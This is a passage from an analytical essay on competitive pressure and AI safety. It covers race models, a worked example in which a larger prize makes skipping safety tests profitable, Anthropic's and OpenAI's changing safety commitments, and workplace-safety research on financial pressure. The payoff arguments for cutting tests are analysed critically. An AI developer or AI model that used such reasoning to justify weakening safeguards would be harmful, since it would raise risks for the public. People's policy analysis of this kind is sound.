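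A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. A team with e at 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with e at 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level and have the same chance of winning, 1/n. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than watching a rival win, so it gains about ε × se/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

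s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams, µ at 2 and e at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to make up for it, although the most capable team still wins. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's precautions depend on how far ahead it is. It can afford only as much safety as leaves the runner-up with nothing to gain by undercutting it. With µ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

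| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. For example, when the relative importance of capability (µ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

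Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their 2013 model of an AI race are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. At the time, Armstrong and colleagues thought this ignorance fairly described AI research, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Frontier companies now watch one another closely, which in this model makes the race more dangerous. However, the model leaves out agreements between teams, and the paper concedes that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

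Enmity in the model, e, equals (V − L) ÷ (V + D), where V is the value of winning, L is the value of a rival's success and D is the cost of a disaster. With L at $50 billion and D at $100 billion, raising V from $100 billion to $300 billion raises e from 0.25 to about 0.63. A larger promised prize therefore has the same effect in the model as more hostility between teams, even if the teams feel none.

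### A worked example

A simpler case with invented numbers shows the effect of the prize more directly. A company is deciding whether to spend two more months testing a model. If it skips the tests, it has a 0.50 chance of winning the race and a 0.90 chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. If it runs them, the chances are 0.45 and 0.96. V is the value of the prize, and D is what the company itself loses if it wins and then causes a disaster. Its expected payoffs are:

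skip the tests: (0.50 × 0.90)V − (0.50 × 0.10)D = 0.45V − 0.05D

run the tests: (0.45 × 0.96)V − (0.45 × 0.04)D = 0.432V − 0.018D

Running the tests is more profitable than skipping them only if the prize, V, is below about 1.78D. Suppose D is $100 billion. With a prize of $100 billion, the company expects $41.4 billion if it runs the tests and $40 billion if it skips them. With a prize of $300 billion, it expects $127.8 billion if it runs them and $130 billion if it skips them. The tests are equally useful in both cases, but the larger promised prize makes skipping them more profitable.

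If D is zero, skipping the tests is better whatever the size of V, unless the tests would remove all risk, in which case the two choices tie at 0.45V. A company may behave as though D were close to zero if most of the harm would fall on other people, or if bankruptcy would cap what it had to pay.

In the example, the runner-up gets nothing. If coming second were worth more than 36% of the prize, running the tests would be worthwhile even with D at zero. The belief that the winner takes nearly everything therefore matters at least as much as the belief that the prize is large.

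It also leaves out disasters that a rival causes. Suppose the company would lose D in those as well, and the rival has a 10% chance of causing one if it wins. The company should then skip the tests whenever V is above 1.5D. If the rival's chance is 50%, the threshold falls to about 0.39D. This is why some claim that a careful company has to hurry because a careless one would otherwise win. The company has the same reason to hurry even if it is wrong about how careless its rival is.

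The rival also has a choice to make. Suppose the two companies have equal chances when they make the same choice, and the one that skips the tests alone has a 0.55 chance of winning. With D at $100 billion, and each company counting only its own disasters, the result depends on the prize:

| Prize | If the rival skips the tests | If the rival runs them | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Run them ($41.4bn against $40.0bn) | Run them ($46.0bn against $44.0bn) | Both run them |
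| $200 billion | Skip them ($85.0bn against $84.6bn) | Run them ($94.0bn against $93.5bn) | Either both run them or both skip them |
| $300 billion | Skip them ($130.0bn against $127.8bn) | Skip them ($143.0bn against $142.0bn) | Both skip them |

At $300 billion both companies skip the tests and expect $130 billion each, although they would expect $142 billion each if both ran them.

Real companies also have reasons for caution that the example leaves out, including the law, their staff's consciences and customers who prefer a reliable product. Some safety work causes no delay, or makes a model easier to sell. But nobody knows the real probabilities, so a company that wants to go faster can easily persuade itself that the tests would achieve little.

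### Later models

In a 2020 model by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts, whether safety regulation benefits society depends on the length of the race. Companies in the model compete over many rounds and copy the strategies that do best. If one of them could reach supremacy soon, those that ignore safety tend to win at society's expense, and regulation helps. If supremacy is a long way off, society gains from some risk-taking under certain conditions, and forcing every company to be cautious then makes things worse. Companies and regulators disagree about whether they are in a short race or a long one.

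In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race between countries to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma. Each side would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would, as in the $200 billion row above. The $300 billion row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by going ahead whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman reason that the power that makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes it extremely damaging to lose control of it or provoke a war over it. Their conclusion holds only if both governments believe the damage would be that great. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will estimate a much lower D and may face a prisoner's dilemma.

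Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the losers accept the result. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, questioned this. It argued that a state which saw a rival about to gain overwhelming power would sabotage the rival's AI projects, by cyberattack or by striking data centres, and that this threat could deter states from racing for the lead. If so, the prize for coming first is smaller than it looks. But this deterrence depends on each state seeing how close the other is to such power, and a false alarm could start a conflict.

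### Automate research or lose to rivals

Anthropic has told investors that it faces this kind of pressure. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company claims it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop" on AI research. Like other listed risks, the claim may overstate how sure Anthropic is, but it is an unusually direct admission that the company feels obliged to automate research because others will.

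Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement must "be pursued very carefully, if at all". He also wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These positions are compatible if Anthropic would lose by stopping only when its rivals carry on. Until such a law exists, though, the company is pursuing something its chief executive wants restricted. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026).

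Amodei's defence is that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices. For example, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races and drawing others into both, when it could improve safety standards from second place. Amodei accepts that this is possible but thinks the effect would be weaker. Neither offers a measurement, though the claim about recruits would be fairly easy to check by asking the other companies.

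### The race with China

For several years, American officials have described AI as a race between nations. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". *Winning the Race*, the Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan, opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

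China's government also wants to lead, and in 2017 it set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its more recent policy puts more weight on using AI than on reaching AGI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% take-up of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Some Chinese companies are aiming for AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named it as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it his company's main objective in February 2025. Alibaba planned at the time to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. It has since said it will spend more, but the four largest American spenders plan about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026 alone.

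This is reasonable evidence that Chinese companies are competing to build very capable AI, but weak evidence that the state is leading a rush to build superintelligence. A government doing so in secret would be unlikely to announce it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of such a sprint helps to create it. Americans who believe that China is racing have a reason to go faster and regulate less, and Chinese officials who see them do so have a reason to respond. The worked example supports part of this argument, because in it a company that wrongly thinks its rival is reckless still cuts its own tests. Han and colleagues similarly wrote in 2020 that the consequences of believing in an AI race can make the race real.

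However, the story cannot have created the whole rivalry. China adopted its AI plan for 2030 before American officials talked much about AGI, and America restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is more convincing as an account of how an existing contest over technology and trade became a race toward a defined goal. Good evidence for this account would be Beijing starting a large superintelligence programme and justifying it by pointing to America's.

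The best-known version of the story is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, an American company's leaders believe they must keep developing AI or lose catastrophically to China. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the scenario speculative science fiction. The scenario has two endings, and the one in which the race continues is far worse, so it was hardly meant to encourage racing. Readers can still remember mainly that China is close behind.

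Governments can also compete and cooperate at once. Around the time of a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

### Pacing the frontier

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would support a pause if several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed "to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). It warned that slowing down alone could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers carried on (*Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, Irish Times, 2026).

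In the worked example, the chance of disaster is 10% when both companies skip the tests. If one company runs them alone, the chance falls to 7.3%, even though the careless company is now more likely to win. Running the tests alone would increase the total risk only if the rival had more than a 64% chance of causing a disaster. But this threshold depends heavily on how much the tests slow the company down. If they cut its chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.30 instead of 0.45, the threshold would drop to 19%. Anthropic's warning is therefore plausible for a long pause but much less so for a short delay.

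Employees took up the subject in July with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which argued that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. A copy of the signatures by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, lists 1,134 people on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Only 18 signatories came from anywhere else, so the letter is no guide to opinion in Chinese laboratories.

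In his September essay, Amodei set out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. According to Mowshowitz, its prospectus likewise states that everything else has to apply across the industry. Amodei opposes a complete halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

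Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make models safe and evaluators enough time to verify their safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a country. A company that automated its safety tests could satisfy Amodei's definition without slowing down, but a limit on capability would still constrain it.

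Rivals were publicly receptive to a slowdown. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Altman told staff OpenAI was considering slowing development. OpenAI had also just delayed its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards, a bigger sacrifice than agreeing in public. *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* (Hornstein) found that some customers dislike the idea of a slowdown. A company that slows alone could lose them to a rival that doesn't.

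### Trust and verification

When a leading company calls for everyone to slow down, people can easily suspect it of protecting its lead. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and telling investors about a $30 trillion market when Amodei made the proposal. Karpf agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but thinks the industry should not be left to police itself. In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted how closely the June call followed Anthropic's filing to sell shares. Amodei also wants America to keep its limits on chip exports while it seeks an agreement with China. Those limits may give Beijing a reason to negotiate, but they can also make the offer look like a way to preserve America's lead.

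Competition law is another obstacle, since competitors who agree to hold back their products may break it. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. That is a strong reason to put limits in legislation, which would also bind companies that refused to sign a voluntary agreement.

Any limit needs a way to detect violations. Amodei compares the embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The evaluators could see a company's training methods as well as its finished models, but no government has arranged for them to work inside Chinese companies. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* suggests that the scale of computing infrastructure makes a slowdown harder to monitor or enforce. Scale does make a gigawatt data centre visible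 to satellites, but they cannot detect whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution in 2023. Chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would check a sample of chips against the developer's records. This method suits a limit on large training runs, but it would be much less useful against automated research, which may consist of thousands of small experiments that look like ordinary work.

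The more a company could gain by cheating, the more reliable the inspectors must be. In the example of the $300 billion prize, if both companies agree to run the tests, one that secretly skips them expects $143 billion instead of $142 billion. If its rival finds out in time, both go back to skipping the tests and expect $130 billion each, so cheating stops paying once the chance of discovery passes about 8%. If the cheat could use the time to automate its research and raise its chance of winning to 0.90, it would expect $234 billion, and inspectors would need to catch it about 88% of the time to deter it.

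## Whether investment pressure weakens safety work

A company's safety work can weaken without the company breaking any agreement or anyone deciding to take more risk. Managers under financial or competitive pressure may test a little less each time. Economists have measured this kind of erosion in factories, mines and laboratories, where injuries and errors leave records. Frontier AI has no comparable records, so the evidence comes mostly from published policies, release dates and accounts from current and former employees.

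### Factories that only just meet the forecast

Investors can react severely when a company's earnings fall slightly short of forecasts. EBay's share price fell 22% when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 were a cent below analysts' forecasts. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether companies put workers at risk when they try to avoid such a miss. They matched injury records from American workplaces between 2002 and 2011 with the earnings of 868 companies.

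OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts to meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about one in 24 workers was injured at companies that met or just beat their financial forecasts, compared with about one in 27 at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Struggling companies tend to miss their forecasts and thriving ones tend to beat them easily, so neither a shortage of money nor rapid growth readily explains why injuries were highest in between. The result is still a correlation, and managers who push their staff hard to hit a target may also run worse workplaces in other ways.

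*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel's summary of their study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, connects the injuries with heavier workloads and with cuts to spending such as training. The link was weaker where managers had a reason to consider the consequences of an injury, because unions were strong, injuries raised the company's insurance costs, or the company relied on government contracts, which it could lose over a poor safety record.

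AI companies have fewer such reminders, because most of the people a dangerous model might harm are neither employees nor customers. But financial scrutiny can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts may therefore protect workers by asking questions, but endanger them by setting earnings targets. Anthropic has faced both since it listed its shares in November 2026.

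### Too little money, or too much to do

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used American data from 2002 to 2009 to study how a shortage of money affects workplace injuries. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its injury rate the following year was higher by about 5.6% of the average. Debt may not have been the cause, since companies with dangerous machinery can borrow more easily by using it as collateral.

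Cohn and Wardlaw used three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a tax holiday in 2004, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. They compared affected companies with similar unaffected ones. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowered the injury rate by an estimated 8% to 12%. They concede that each result has other possible explanations, but a single alternative explanation would have to fit all three. They argue that safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits are slow to appear and hard to value. According to *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), injuries also increase after a company breaks its loan terms and its creditors step in to cut costs.

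Safety can also suffer when money is plentiful. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied American metal mines, whose owners cannot control world prices. A 1% rise in the price of a mine's metal led to 0.15% more injuries and illnesses per full-time worker and 0.13% more safety violations. When prices are high, each hour of training or repair costs more in lost output. Some mines had a parent company that also mined another metal. When the price of that other metal rose, the parent had more cash but no new incentive to speed up production at the first mine, and the injury rate there fell.

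In late 2026, the pressure on safety work at frontier AI companies seems to come more from high demand than from a shortage of cash. Anthropic has plenty of money but too little compute, and chips it uses for safety tests cannot also serve customers or train the next model. OpenAI has much larger losses, so a lack of money is more likely to affect its safety work if funding tightens.

### Racing to publish a protein

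The closest parallel to a race between AI companies comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the first to publish gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used a public database with objective quality scores for each structure. They estimated each protein's potential from what scientists knew before starting, such as how many papers already discussed it.

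Scientists were 60% more likely to race to solve proteins near the top of this scale than those near the bottom. They finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, the average low-potential structure was better than about three-quarters of the high-potential ones.

To check whether important proteins were simply harder to solve, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to cover many kinds of protein and who cared less about being first. The quality of their work fell less steeply as a protein's potential rose, which points to competition as a cause. In Hill and Stein's survey experiment across several sciences, researchers led to expect more competition planned to work faster and do fewer checks.

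This supports the idea that a larger promised prize can itself lead people to rush their work, as it does in models of an AI race. But these scientists mostly could not see their rivals' progress, whereas AI companies can see a good deal of it. Other teams also redid many of the poor structures later, recovering most of the lost quality at a total cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. Although an AI company can repeat a rushed test, it cannot recall a model that someone has stolen or downloaded.

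### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time and resources it spent on safety tests. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary, says the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester called this "reckless".

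The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development security tests come under pressure* notes that the safety report for OpenAI's o3-mini mentions fine-tuning, or extra training that can bring out dangerous skills, only for the older GPT-4o, so readers could not tell how well the newer models would do on the same biological task. A former employee also criticised OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", which are versions of a model still in development.

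OpenAI replied that these checkpoints were almost identical to the released models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated safety framework.

Eight sources are reasonably good evidence that testing time fell, but weaker evidence that the tests got worse, since software can now run in hours some checks that once took people weeks. The report's sources could not separate the influence of investors from that of competitors, and Google, Meta and xAI were all releasing strong models at the time.

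### Late and missing reports

When companies release a new model, they usually publish a report on its testing and limits, known as a model card or system card. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, and published one with fairly little detail about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a commitment it made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

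OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no system card and told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities before release.

These delays are documented, but it is unclear from the dates whether the companies skipped any tests or only the paperwork. Google had far more cash than its AI rivals, so a shortage of money probably did not cause its delay. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish such reports with new frontier models since January 2026, so failing to publish one now has more serious consequences than it did in 2025.

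### Commitments that depend on rivals

OpenAI updated its framework days after the report on its testing. A new clause lets it adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its standards but is not evidence that it has done so.

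Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind, already had a similar clause in a footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on GovAI's research blog, traces how the clause grew until the company restructured the whole policy around it.

| Version | What Anthropic promised about stopping |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | To pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival |
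| October 2024 | The same, but it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | No general promise to pause, and a promise to delay in two specified situations |
| April 2026 | The same, with a statement that it might also consider pausing in other situations |

The February 2026 rewrite kept the safeguards Anthropic was already using against chemical and biological weapons. It turned stronger safeguards, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not promise to follow alone. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from demanding safeguards and could relax them if its rivals fell short, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do so or if it has a clear lead.

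The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one, or if every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. The company makes no such promise when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a company in a race is most tempted to cut its tests. Anthropic argues that stopping then would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

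Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for changing its policy that were unrelated to rivals. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous. More realistic laboratory trials took so long that better models existed by the time the trials ended. The company also said it might be unable to achieve some of its earlier policy's safeguards alone. Williams and Freund add that under the old rule, the company had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have required expensive safeguards or a pause.

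An Anthropic executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund at first viewed the change to the company's safety policy rather negatively, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to think it was better for the company to be open about its limits than to make a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the company broke promises on which many people had based important decisions.

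Both criticisms are valid. Anthropic had allowed people to believe the pause was binding, and outsiders lost a simple way to hold the company to account. But Anthropic announced and explained the change before it reached the higher thresholds, which is better than quietly ignoring the rule later.

Smaller revisions have both loosened and tightened Anthropic's safety commitments. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, the company narrowed its security standard to no longer require protecting models against sophisticated insiders, explaining that the dangers at that level did not depend mainly on such people. In 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. It also reduced guaranteed access to fully unredacted reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least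 200 employees.

Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the rewrite, and no published document attributes the change to investors. The company was raising money that month, but it raised money so often that the timing is weak evidence of investor pressure. Legal caution is a more plausible financial motive, since a company preparing to go public has a reason to withdraw a promise it doubts it can keep.

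### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to use over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* recounts that Leike had disagreed with the company's leadership over safety. Leike also said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

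Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20%. In reply to Leike's criticism, Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The company said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups.

OpenAI did dissolve the team, and Leike knew its budget when he made his complaint. The claim that the team never received the promised compute rests on anonymous sources, but OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing figures. Even if kept, the promise would have mattered less over time, because it covered only 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, the same amount would be 2% of it.

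This case is the closest to what Cohn and Wardlaw found in factories. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, takes years to pay off, while a product team can quickly show what it would earn from extra chips. But in 2023 and 2024 OpenAI was shorter of chips than of money, and it had to divide the chips among all its teams.

### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, asks independent experts to grade AI companies on safety. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI smarter than people.

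In July 2025, Google DeepMind said similar ratings did not take all of its safety work into account. The objection is fair, since graders rely heavily on what companies publish. The institute's campaigning is a reason to be cautious about its choice of criteria, though that choice may affect the companies' ranking less than their grades.

Meta, which then had a very profitable advertising business, scored well below Anthropic and OpenAI, which depended on outside investors. These grades are hard to reconcile with the view that financial pressure is the main cause of weak safety practices, since the companies with the most secure finances should then have done best. However, eight companies are too few to establish much, and their founders' attitudes may matter more than their finances.

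### Evidence of restraint

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. On the eve of the share sale, the *Financial Times* had also reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). A company concerned only with its share price would be unlikely to choose those two weeks for such news.

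Anthropic probably gives up less by pausing general releases than it appears to. The company already sells one of the strongest models and has been short of compute, so it can fill its data centres without releasing a new model. The pause alone also does not stop it from training models or using them in its own research, where some of the most serious risks could arise. How much it gives up will depend on how long the pause lasts and whether rivals overtake it in the meantime.

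OpenAI had earlier delayed its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. In China, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot accepted the lower score even though buyers compare scores. The model kept most of its improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33%. But a developer that publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot did, loses control over how people use it, and removing knowledge during training is one of the few precautions that may still work after that.

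Companies also argue that investment pays for safety work. Anthropic says in its policy that a developer that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research. Testing how a very capable model might deceive people does require access to such a model and a lot of compute. Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that could find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The company judged its own success, but it did so by comparing the system with rewards programmes it had run over about five months.

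The mining study gives this argument some support, because extra cash made mines safer when it came without a reason to produce more. AI investors rarely provide money on those terms. They expect new models and rapid growth, which makes it harder for companies to take time over safety. The evidence would be stronger if companies published how much of their staff and compute they devote to safety, so outsiders could see whether that share rises or falls as companies raise more money.

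### Telling the causes apart

A company's budget, its rivals, its customers and its sincere views about risk can all lead it to test less, but each should produce a somewhat different pattern of cuts. If a shortage of money is responsible, cuts to safety work should come when funding tightens or shortly before the company reports its results, and should affect slow research before legally required tests. If rivalry is responsible, testing times should shrink around competitors' launches, even at companies with plenty of cash. Google's late model card and the changes to Anthropic's policy fit rivalry better than a shortage of money.

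Haste caused by strong demand is harder to distinguish from haste caused by rivalry because both occur when the market is booming. The clearest sign would be how a company allocates its own chips and engineers. A company with more demand than it can supply would move them from safety to sales, and move them back once new data centres opened. A company mainly afraid of a rival would be more likely to use the new capacity to train its next model.

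Some reductions in testing reflect an honest judgement that the tests were not useful. In those cases, safety researchers should agree with the change, and the company should be willing to explain it even when no launch is near. The company should also tighten its rules when the evidence supports stricter ones. Anthropic's 2026 revisions partly meet this standard, since some of them added oversight. But people who expect to profit from a model may find arguments for releasing it more convincing than they otherwise would, so money can influence even a sincere judgement.

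Accounts from former employees provide a little evidence. For *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic, who said the company had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew. It now has more than 5,000 employees. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of AI that puts safety and people at the centre. Five people are too few to represent the company, and growth funded by investors could weaken its culture even if no investor asked it to take a risk.

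Anthropic's stock market listing will provide a better test. If its releases cluster just before the end of a quarter, or it cuts safety staff after missing a forecast, that would suggest the same pressure that Caskey and Ozel found in factories. Lending could provide evidence sooner. If a company cuts safety work after renegotiating its loans, that would fit the pattern researchers have observed after companies break loan terms.

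### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to limit investors' influence through its legal form. Because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors may choose a safer course that earns less, and they have some protection if shareholders complain. The law does much less to make them choose that course. Directors must balance profit against other interests, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue over the balance, and the public cannot. Courts also tend to accept decisions made by directors who are informed and have no personal interest in the outcome.

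The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power because its trustees elect and can remove a majority of the board. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which lets them choose the remaining directors. Other employees have a special class of shares with votes on a few matters.

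| Decision | Who makes it | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Electing most of the directors | The Trust | Founders and employees together, in Mowshowitz's reading |
| Electing the other directors | Shareholders, with the founders' company holding 50.1% | No outside shareholder |
| Changing the safety policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | The Trust, but only by replacing directors |
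| Ordering an outside review of a risk report | The Trust | The board, by amending the safety policy |

Ordinary shareholders cannot remove the board to make it release models faster. The Trust could appoint directors who would dismiss Amodei or reject a change to the safety policy, but it does not vote on the policy itself. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. The Trust will control the company if enough founders leave, which Fortune reports means fewer than three remaining in their joint company for 90 days. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not specifically for AI safety.

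Formal authority can also be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which belonged to a nonprofit and had no fiduciary duty to investors, dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid". Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and many had been expecting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board had not cited safety as its reason, but Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if they dismissed a popular chief executive while thousands of employees held valuable shares.

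Even if the founders and trustees agreed to slow down, the company would still have to pay its bills, because neither the Trust's directors nor the founders, through their votes, can cancel its main compute commitments.

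## When to believe what AI companies claim

A company with spending commitments it cannot cancel has a strong reason to sound sure of its technology, whatever its researchers think in private. Brown and Michael found that people's confidence in a new technology depends a good deal on their position. They drew mainly on their interviews about xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people.

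### Who was sure about pig organs

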